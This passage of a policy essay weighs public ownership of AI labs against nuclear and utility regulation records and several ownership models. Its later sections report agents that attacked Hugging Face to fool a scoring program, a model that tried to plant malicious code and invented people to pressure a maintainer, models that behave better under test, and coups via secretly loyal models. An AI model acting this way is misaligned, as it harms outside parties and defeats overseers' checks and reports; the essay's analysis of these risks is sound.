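Safety also depends on how well the regulator does its job. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, find that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tends to send its less experienced inspectors to nuclear plants far from its regional offices. They estimate that doubling inspectors' experience would raise staff scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. They value this small gain at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry.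 The government could achieve some of it by reassigning inspectors among plants.

### When governments break the rules

The best evidence here that directly compares public and private owners concerns pollution and drinking water. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and about 89 percent of the water utilities. The study adjusts for differences such as a plant's size, its past violations, its state and the income of the surrounding county.

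| Measure | Average for all owners | Difference under public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean-air rules in a given year | Just over 11% | About 1 percentage point higher |
| Power plants and hospitals with serious clean-air violations in a given year | Just over 5% | About 1 percentage point higher |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 0.02 higher |
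| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 0.18 higher |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. A public water utility would commit one extra health violation about every 50 years and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. Monitoring violations are failures to test the water properly or report the results. They may be a better guide to how owners behave, because a utility with a dirty river or well can break a health limit through no fault of its own. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air comparison to all types of large facility, they found no significant difference between public and private owners.

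Regulators also seem to be more lenient with public owners. Public power plants and hospitals that broke clean-air rules were about 20 percent less likely than private ones to pay a fine, though about equally likely to receive some kind of sanction. Public water utilities were about 3 percentage points less likely to face formal enforcement, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute these results to politics. A private company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or water bills. A fine on a city falls on the same residents the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator can close a city's only water system.

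Public bodies also have political allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental damage from its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had already suggested in 1977 that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible".

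Another possible explanation is that public utilities and hospitals are often providers of last resort, taking on places and patients that private firms avoid. Statistical controls may not fully account for this. Konisky himself warned against reading the study as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He said that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure, and that governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

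### Rocky Flats

After 1954 the AEC licensed private reactors, but its own weapons plants needed no licence. One of them, Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear bombs. The government owned the plant, and a private contractor, Dow Chemical, ran it.

In September 1957, plutonium caught fire at the Rocky Flats plant and destroyed the filters that kept it out of the outside air. An AEC spokesman put the damage at $50,000, but it was more than $800,000. In 1965 another fire exposed 400 employees to airborne plutonium, and 25 of them received more than 17 times the federal limit. A still larger fire in May 1969 consumed about $20 million worth of plutonium and did another $50 million of damage. Investigators later found that the AEC had ignored safety recommendations made after the 1957 fire that might have prevented the 1969 fire.

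Outsiders struggled to learn what was happening at the plant. When independent scientists found plutonium in the surrounding soil, Dow would not cooperate with them and the AEC would not discuss their findings. Colorado's health department learned only after the 1969 fire that the plant had been burying radioactive waste. State law prohibited this, but the plant was exempt as a supplier to the AEC.

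The AEC had all the powers that ownership is supposed to provide. It could have inspected any room, stopped production or replaced Dow without a new rule. But it wanted plutonium cores, and even after the 1969 fire its chairman stressed the need to keep the plant running. Production stopped only in 1989, after the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the site. Rockwell, which had taken over from Dow by then, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

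Supporters of public ownership could reasonably blame the contractors, since Dow also concealed leaks of radioactive tritium in 1968. A plant run by public employees might have been more open. But a nationalised AI lab would quite possibly have a contractor too, because contractors run most US national laboratories.

Rocky Flats was part of a much larger system in which the Energy Department and its predecessors regulated their own nuclear safety. They had done so since 1946, according to *Department of Energy* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Nuclear Safety* (2008), GAO counted more than 200 high-hazard sites that the department still oversaw and regulated. GAO thought that independent outside regulators would be more cost-effective, but the department studied the idea at length and decided that switching would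 cost more than it was worth.

A political order can change safety rules sooner at sites the government owns than at sites it only regulates. For decades, American nuclear sites had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses were already below the legal limit. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt what he called science-based radiation limits. The Energy Department dropped the principle at its own sites first. Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026) reports that workers there could now receive up to five times more radiation.

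The NRC moved to drop the principle for private plants in July 2026, but it expected to need months to finish the new regulations, according to Fortune (2026). Its chairman said the exposure limits themselves would not change. The regulator gave in to the president too, but more slowly, which gave opponents more time to object.

### Where public owners did well

The Energy Department's record is better than Rocky Flats suggests. GAO criticised the department's internal oversight for lacking independence, but the same report credited the department with a historically good record on injuries and radiation exposure. Mother Jones cites a 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory, one of the department's own laboratories, which found that workers' doses had been substantially below the legal limit because of the extra precautions. So a public owner kept its workers' radiation doses well below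 the legal limit for years without an outside regulator enforcing it.

The evidence on water is also less one-sided than Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest. They discuss a 2008 study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, which concluded that public and private water systems complied about equally well once other factors were equal. Konisky and Teodoro dispute that summary and think the study's detailed results largely agree with their own, but neither study found a large gap.

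Prisons are a more favourable example for public ownership. ESMOR, a private company, hired unsuitable guards at its New Jersey detention centre, and public managers would have had less to gain from doing so.

People who want to nationalise AI for safety mostly fear a catastrophe, so nuclear disasters may be a more relevant test, but the record is too short to show which kind of ownership is safer. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, while private companies owned Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Hausman measures only smaller failures, and she has to presume that plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a disaster. A public owner that is worse at filing water quality reports could still be better at preventing a meltdown.

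### Differences between reactors and AI labs

These results may not fully apply to AI, because reactors are easier to regulate. The United States has about a hundred reactors, which stay in one place, and most have been running for decades. Their owners report each reactor's power output to the NRC every day. An AI lab may replace its best model within months and use the new one internally before outsiders hear of it, and a thief could carry away a copy on a hard drive.

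AI companies also have less to lose from an accident. A reactor that malfunctions often stops earning money, but a lab whose agents break into another company can keep selling its models. A typical nuclear plant earns $1 million, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, in a little over eight hours. If Governor Newsom gets the power he wants to order emergency shutdowns, AI companies will have more of the incentive to avoid accidents that Hausman credits for safer reactors.

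Safety is also harder to measure in AI. Hausman could count fires and malfunctions because every plant had to report them, whether or not anyone was hurt. California did not require a report of the break-in at Hugging Face. Until AI companies have to report near misses in a standard form, nobody will be able to do a similar study of AI, whoever owns the labs.

The greatest difference is that a reactor can't try to deceive its inspectors, whereas some unreleased AI models reportedly behave better when they detect a test or invent explanations for odd results. The nuclear record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that private firms doing dangerous work can't be regulated, but almost no evidence against the threshold version, which concerns systems that might outwit whoever is in charge.

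The findings about institutions probably carry over to AI better, because they depend more on how politicians and managers behave than on physics. An agency that wants a technology to succeed may be lenient about its risks, whether the technology is a reactor or an AI model. The Commerce Department promotes American business and also houses the government's main civilian testers of AI. If the state became a large shareholder in AI companies, it would have another reason to be lenient with them.

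A nationalised frontier lab would also be more like Rocky Flats than a city waterworks. It would work in secret, with the president's support, on something the government urgently wanted. Most of the public owners that Konisky and Teodoro studied were local governments, with far less influence in Washington, and regulators still fined them less often than private owners. A law that nationalised a lab would therefore need to put it under a separate regulator that could enter the building and stop the work, as the NRC can at a private reactor.

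## Which public would own it

A nationalised lab would answer to a separate regulator only as long as its owner allowed it, so it matters who the owner is. Supporters of public ownership disagree about which public they mean. Sanders means Americans, Cooper means working people, and others mean everyone on Earth. The claim that governing AI requires public ownership changes depending on which public is meant. To someone who thinks superintelligence belongs to humanity, an American state lab would belong to about 4 percent of the world's people.

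| Owner | Who decides | Who has no say | What could stop abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national state | The government of the day | Everyone abroad | Elections, courts and officials who refuse orders |
| Workers or others affected | Their elected representatives | Anyone outside the chosen electorate | New elections and the law of the state |
| Purpose trusts | Trustees bound to a stated purpose | People whose interests no trust's purpose covers | Courts, and other trusts with other purposes |
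| A group of states | Member governments | Non-members | Special majorities and shared off switches |
| Shareholders worldwide | Directors whom the shareholders elect | People too poor to buy shares | The host government's laws |

### One national state

If a national government owned a superintelligence, the people running that government would decide how to use it. Voters could remove them and courts could overrule them, but both checks rest partly on the government's need for many people to carry out its orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies this point to police and armies. A government that badly mistreats the families its soldiers come from risks having those soldiers overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let a state break up protests before they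 put pressure on it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it would behave normally until it was running in ministries and military units. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist.

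Company executives could try the second and third of these, so private ownership doesn't remove the danger. But an executive would still have to overcome the state's armed forces, while a president whose government owned the lab would already command them. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the same capabilities. A public lab would need these safeguards at least as much as a private one.

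Secrecy would make them hard to enforce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Many people on the American left worry about the Trump administration in particular. Meyerson, a democratic socialist who supports public co-ownership of AI, thinks President Trump takes government stakes in companies to control things and put his name on them. He quotes his mentor, the socialist Michael Harrington: "any idiot can nationalize a company. The question is, can he socialize a company?" The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank that opposes the Sanders plan, asks whether the left really wants to hand the country's most influential businesses to a "proto-authoritarian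 regime".

Supporters can reply that presidents leave office while the shares remain, and that Sanders's bill would put a commission between the president and the shares' votes. Wilkins and Tucker defend government stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), even though they see Trump's agencies using such stakes to influence companies. The supporters' reply is good against an ordinary bad president but weaker against the coups that Davidson and his colleagues describe, because after such a coup the next election would change nothing.

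The World Socialist Web Site objects that under the Sanders plan the state would join the technology companies' owners as a junior partner, while the working class would "own nothing, control nothing and decide nothing". On this view, the American state doesn't represent the public under any president, so giving it shares wouldn't create public ownership.

Keeping the lab and the government separate also provides a check, which Bostrom calls a "dual veto", because a dangerous project then needs the consent of both. Anthropic used its veto in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms. This protection isn't reliable, because another company might have accepted the terms, but nationalisation would remove it altogether.

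### Control without title

A government can gain much of an owner's power over a company without acquiring it. Cheng and Katzke call this soft nationalisation, and they expect the United States to go through it as AI becomes more important to national security. They sort the government's options into thirteen groups, each running from mild to severe. Officials might begin by asking a lab for reports and end by stationing staff there permanently. They might first advise its managers, then demand board seats, and finally choose its executives. They could also move from registering computer chips to deciding who may use them. Buying shares is one option, but most of the others don't require it.

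In one scenario, set in 2029, American intelligence suggests that China is developing swarms of drones that can fight without human control. The US government makes the labs devote substantial resources to military AI and puts its own representatives on their boards. It also requires security clearances for important researchers, restricts what they may share abroad and introduces permits for the best chips. The shareholders still own the labs and receive the profits, but the government has made many of the decisions that would otherwise have been theirs.

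Cheng and Katzke are making a forecast and don't recommend any of these measures. They think full nationalisation is less likely because it would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and because some of the labs are closely tied to companies worth more than $1 trillion. The government could probably get what it wants by less drastic means.

One fair objection is that the term "soft nationalisation" covers too much. Most industries are subject to inspections and reporting duties, but they are not usually described as nationalised, even softly. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* also uses the term differently, for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. A writer who uses it may therefore mean either state control without shares or shares that bring little control.

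The US government typically owns no stock in American arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but Bostrom thinks it controls them more closely than it does most private firms. It is their main customer, and it decides who gets a security clearance and what the companies may tell foreigners. It places its own employees in their factories and can order the companies to put government work first.

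*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects on free-market grounds that the line between public and private decisions begins to disappear once Washington is a company's customer, regulator, subsidiser and shareholder at the same time. The worry is reasonable, and only one of those four roles involves ownership. Gradual government control may also face less scrutiny than open nationalisation, since Congress would debate a takeover but might never vote on the separate steps.

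China already relies heavily on controlling companies it does not own. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of its leading AI labs, are private companies. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A small shareholding can also give the state considerable influence. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of three board seats. The state can also act without owning any shares. In 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

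The Chinese case suggests that a state can control AI companies without owning them, but this control does not put the public in charge. Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out of power, and they would have no more influence over DeepSeek if the state bought all of it.

### Workers and others affected

Some socialists therefore want an owner other than the government. The Jacobin essay that called for democratising AI as well as nationalising it opposes leaving decisions to the labs' executives, their engineers or even elected officials. Its starting point is whom AI development affects, and how deeply. Workers whose jobs are at risk of automation may well come first by that measure.

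The test is harder to apply to superintelligence than to a workplace. If a hospital introduces software that schedules nurses, it is fairly clear that the nurses and patients should have a say. But a system that could do almost all intellectual work would affect nearly everyone's job, and a catastrophe could kill people who had never used it. Nobody could then claim a special right to decide because they were more affected, and the electorate would be the whole world.

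Cooper wants "100% public ownership and workers’ control". If this means control by a lab's own staff, a small and well-paid group would decide for everyone else. OpenAI's staff had that kind of power in 2023, when they got their chief executive reinstated. If it means control by working people in general, some body would have to organise the elections and enforce the results. That body would probably be a state, which leaves open who controls the state.

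Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* suggests purpose trusts instead. A purpose trust holds property for an aim, such as protecting the environment, rather than for named people, such as someone's children. The clothing company Patagonia adopted a version in 2022, when its founding family gave all the voting shares to a trust that protects the company's values. The essay proposes several trusts with different aims, so that no single authority, including the federal government, would have to decide what AI is for.

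Spreading control among trusts would make it harder for any one person to seize all of it. But trustees have to interpret their trust's purpose, and nobody can vote them out unless the trust's rules allow it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, and its limited control over the board shows how much a trust's influence depends on the shares and powers it receives. Trusts with separate labs might also race one another as companies do, with the trustees of each believing that their own purpose should win.

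Other socialists reject nationalisation because they object to the technology itself. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* argues that investors spend billions on AI to make human knowledge cheap. Workers can bargain for higher pay because they know things that employers need. When a machine supplies the same knowledge for less, they lose that power whether a state or a billionaire owns the machine. The essay calls for a socialist movement against AI.

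A public owner could choose not to replace workers with AI, since owners don't have to use what they own. But a government that paid its citizens a dividend from AI profits would be strongly tempted to replace workers, because doing so would increase the dividend. And if AI is harmful whoever owns it, the natural remedy is a law restricting its use rather than public ownership.

Case (2026), in *Nationalization*, makes a communist argument against state ownership. The Communist Party USA published it on its website, but Case speaks only for himself. He thinks AI has outgrown national borders, that its effects on workers can't be confined within them, and that putting it under one state could intensify rivalry between countries. In April 2026 Sanders held a forum at which American, Canadian and Chinese scientists discussed the dangers of superintelligence, and Case says nationalisation would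 encourage the competition that the forum was meant to warn against. He wants governments to internationalise AI and its energy supply. He also wants public control of the financial services that would fund AI development and help for the workers it displaces. He doesn't explain who would vote in this arrangement or how it would bind a government that disagreed.

### An owner larger than one country

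The economist Cecilia Rikap raises the same problem as Case. In Jacobin's summary of her view, an American plan to nationalise AI falls into a "nationalist trap" because people all over the world supplied the data but only Americans would own the result. She wants "international, democratic control" and new public institutions.

Her objection is a problem for anyone who relies on the argument from collective authorship. On that argument, billions of people are owed a share because their writing and pictures trained the models, and most of them live outside the United States. A fund that pays only Americans would transfer the proceeds from a small group to a larger one and leave most of those people with nothing. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fear that advanced AI could concentrate power over poorer countries unless ownership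 and economic incentives change, and they propose treating AI as a commons. Somebody would still have to make the rules for a commons, and there are several proposals for who should do it.

One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member states fund and govern together. A "CERN for AI" would be a joint civilian project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can do. Bostrom accepts that other great powers might find such a project fairer and more acceptable than an American one. He doubts it could keep secrets, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. Particle physics doesn't have this problem, because nobody can do much harm with a stolen result. He also expects the project to need enormous public funding and to move more slowly than the companies,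 which would carry on unless governments stopped them.

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more commercial precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members invested money and received a return on it, along with satellite service and access to the technology. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system, and other firms competed to build it.

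Votes depended on use. The United States had 60.1 percent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent later, so nothing could pass without its support. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over the budget or a contract lasted more than 60 days, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 percent, so the Europeans couldn't block a decision forever.

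Intelsat worked. It reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had promised to renegotiate later in return for favourable terms at the start, and in 1973 a new agreement capped its vote at 40 percent. A similar promise would be less reliable in a project to build superintelligence, because the strongest member might no longer need the others by the time the talks began.

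MacAskill, writing alone, tries to guard against this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would receive 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale.

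A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing the model's weights, deploying the model or changing its basic aims would take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement may matter more. Companies and individuals could buy shares from the last 23 percent but couldn't vote them. If they bought all 23 percent and only governments' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

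The founders would also have physical means of enforcing their rights. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would split the encrypted model weights among the founders, and using them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. This could stop an American president from taking the system. But if each founder could use the kill switches alone, any one of the nine could threaten to halt the project.

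MacAskill admits that the arrangement would be unjust to most of the world's people, but he defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything. China could join, but not as a founder. He tentatively thinks such a project is the best feasible option, though he worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private firms would. People who fear AI itself will object that the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks it would be worth it if a large lead let the project slow down at the dangerous moments. That depends on whether the members would slow down after paying so much to get ahead.

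### Bostrom's shares for the world

Bostrom would spread ownership through the stock market. In the fullest version of his open global investment model, one American company leads the development of AGI, and anyone in the world can buy its shares, including pension funds, charities and foreign governments. No country could hold more than a high limit, such as 20 percent. The model also works with several competing companies, which is closer to the situation today.

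The government would keep its power to regulate. It could forbid an unsafe product, or stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could put data centres abroad to make the promise harder to break. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys that keep American data centres running, so that the data centres would stop if enough of those governments withheld their signals.

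He gives three main reasons for this design. It would rely on property law, which is old and well tested, rather than on a new treaty organisation for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company, and would offer America's rivals a share of the gains as an alternative to racing or sabotage. The design is also close to what already exists, so it could start soon.

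Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide stock ownership probably has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal share in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further.

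The comparison is useful against the assumption that a national project would be equal, but it is better evidence about money than about power. Bostrom's model allows different classes of shares, which in his example carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose the founders held one share in every hundred, each with 1,000 votes, while everyone else's shares had one vote each. The founders would then cast 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 percent. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the stock market doesn't ensure this. Anthropic's founders, for example, kept their majority of the general votes when the company listed its shares.

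Online critics objected that the model would reward founders and early investors who, in their view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains heavily, short of confiscation. Others doubted that any foreign government would trust an American promise while Trump was president. Bostrom pointed out that foreigners still buy American assets. That shows some confidence in American property law, but a government that expected superintelligence to decide its future would probably want more assurance than a bond investor does.

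The most serious criticism is that a temporary arrangement could become permanent. Bostrom intends his model for the period before full superintelligence, after which societies may need to rethink how they govern themselves. By then the company might be the most powerful organisation in the world, with rich and influential shareholders in every capital who had bought their stakes on the promise that nobody would take them away. The defences against seizure could also hinder regulators. A government can enforce an order to stop training because it can send someone to the data centre, which is harder if the data centre is in another country.

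Bostrom recognises that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. He suggests that government representatives might work inside the company, or that an oversight board might monitor it continuously. His alternative to nationalisation would then look a lot like soft nationalisation.

### What each owner would need first

A single legislature could create a national owner if the courts would enforce the transfer. Making that owner safe would take longer. Independent audits, access for Congress and the courts, and rules against AI systems loyal to individuals would have to be in place before the government took over the lab, because a government that already had exclusive control would have little reason to accept them.

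Workers' control would need a law defining who counts as a worker and how workers vote. Purpose trusts would need someone to hand over the shares, write the purposes and pay for a body that could take negligent trustees to court. Bostrom's model needs the least preparation, since some of the companies already sell shares to the public. But he describes ownership as only half of the picture; the other half is government rules on what the companies may do. His model therefore can't support the claim that ownership has to come before regulation.

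A worldwide owner would have to meet the most conditions. States would have to agree on who belonged, how they voted and who kept the model weights. They would also have to stop frontier training outside the joint project, or the project would be just another competitor. MacAskill's plan includes such a ban, along with trade penalties for countries that refuse to join. To trust one another, members would also have to check that nobody was training a model in secret.

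An agreement of this kind is already a demanding form of AI governance. States that could enforce a ban on training outside their own project could enforce the same ban without a project, which is roughly what Barnett wants. So if humanity is the public that must own superintelligence, the precondition claim has the order backwards, because governments would have to govern AI together before they could establish joint ownership.

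Defenders of joint ownership reasonably reply that states may refuse to sign a ban unless they get something for it. Equity and a vote on the most important decisions might persuade a country to give up its own programme when an appeal to safety would not. Intelsat attracted its European members in a similar way. They considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for access to the American one and a say in how it was run. They got both by signing an agreement eight months before Intelsat had a satellite in orbit.

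## Whether an owner could control a superintelligence

Even if one of these owners took over a leading lab and nobody disputed its ownership, the owner's wishes would still have to pass through the board, the engineers and the AI system before being carried out, and the owner could rely less on the law at each step.

An owner with enough votes can choose the directors, and a court will enforce the result. Officials can influence who holds that power without owning a stake, as when OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control of the company after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The directors can give the engineers orders and dismiss anyone who refuses, but they can't stop people from resigning, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman.

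A court order cannot make a model obey its engineers. Engineers train a model to predict enormous amounts of data and then adjust the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which stage of progress. If a model has learned to pursue something nobody intended, its owner cannot change that by dismissing the engineers.

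What a superintelligence can do depends on what it can access, such as the internet or a bank account. An owner can restrict that access, but only with technical barriers that the system may be able to get around.

An employer normally understands an employee's work well enough to check it, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* warns that a superintelligence might understand its overseers far better than they understood it. The paper holds that people's ability to shut down an AI system that holds public authority must be "technically guaranteed rather than merely legally specified", and must not depend on skills those people lack.

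Suppose that a lab's staff follow the owner's instructions 90 percent of the time and the system follows the staff's instructions half the time. The owner gets its way 45 percent of the time, and perfectly obedient staff would raise that only to 50 percent. If the system followed instructions 99 percent of the time, the same change would raise the owner's success rate from 89 to 99 percent. So who owns a lab matters more as its engineers get better at controlling its AI systems.

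### Two incidents in July 2026

OpenAI had full legal control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it owned the models and employed the people running them. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

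The instructions allowed only one route to a solution, and that route could not work for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help one another.

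The agents also developed a chain of command. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that set up the message board passed its work to a successor with more computing resources as its own budget ran low. The successor then assigned jobs to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to the successor. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain this behavior.

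OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but it did not learn that its agents were responsible for the attack until days after Hugging Face had ended it.

Wijk and colleagues say that even afterwards, they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI help. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through them. Some of the attacking agents ran on that same model. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

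A public owner would have faced the same problem, though it could have ordered a wider inquiry. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded how well its safeguards had worked from the inquiry and allowed the company to remove non-public information from their report. A regulator with the right powers could also have required a wider inquiry. California is now seeking answers through its lawsuit.

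The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which The Record calls a "government-owned research body", while it was testing the hacking skills of seven models. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer reviewing it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

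AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common practice in such tests. The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They were able to shut the agents down, but as at OpenAI, nobody knew in time that this was necessary.

Anthropic owned Mythos 5 and AISI only ran it, so the case is an imperfect test of public ownership. But it shows that a public operator with no shareholders can make much the same mistake as a private one. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also cautions against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. At the time, it could not be certain when the agent understood that its targets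 were real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three more cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised Mythos-style attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. None of these models was a superintelligence, and people could still switch them off.

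### Proof of control, or a ban

The incidents suggest a rival to the precondition claim: nobody should build superintelligence until someone can show that people would control it. The Statement on Superintelligence (2025), the Future of Life Institute's petition, takes this position, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

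The scientific condition would apply equally to public and private labs. The demand for public support is closer to the legitimacy version of the precondition claim, but voters could give or refuse their consent without owning shares in a lab. Public ownership wouldn't establish their consent either, since people might want the state to take over a lab to stop it from building a superintelligence.

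The case for a moratorium starts from how little anyone knows about controlling a superintelligence. In TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says that losing control is the default outcome of building machines this capable. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, finds it odd that some leaders expect AI to find solutions nobody has thought of but don't expect it to escape the constraints people devise.

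Some people building these systems share part of this worry. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wrote in September that labs had not solved alignment (making AI do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, partly because the models will more often notice that they are being tested.

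Supporters of a moratorium can add that a government can lift an unnecessary ban but may be unable to undo a loss of control. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives the main practical objection. The cost of building superintelligence falls every year and more groups are trying, so stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The standard of proof is also a problem, because nobody can test their control of a superintelligence before one exists, and evidence from weaker systems may not carry over. A strict reading of the petition might therefore mean a permanent ban, which some of its supporters would accept.

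Sceptics think there is nothing to ban. Mint's *How Worried Should We Be About AI’s Threat to Humanity?* (2023) describes scientists who called warnings of this threat a distraction fed by science fiction, or even a marketing ploy, and wanted regulators to address disinformation and bias. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) argues more carefully that AI might help to cure cancer but still fails at simple tasks and will need human supervision for most work for the foreseeable future.

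The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later doesn't refute Albergotti, since he allowed for brilliant results alongside basic mistakes. The Hugging Face attack fits his forecast less well, because hundreds of agents organised a complicated project over several days without supervision. If superintelligence is nevertheless impossible, the threshold version of the precondition claim will never apply. A ban would still have drawbacks, because governments would have to enforce it by limiting real training runs, and owners would still have to control agents like those in the July attack.

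### The owner's choice not to build

Defenders of public ownership can reasonably reply that the surest way to control a dangerous system is not to build it, and the owner decides whether to build it. Private owners make that decision under pressure from investors and rivals. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies showed that a private lab can stop for a while, but neither had any assurance that others would do the same.

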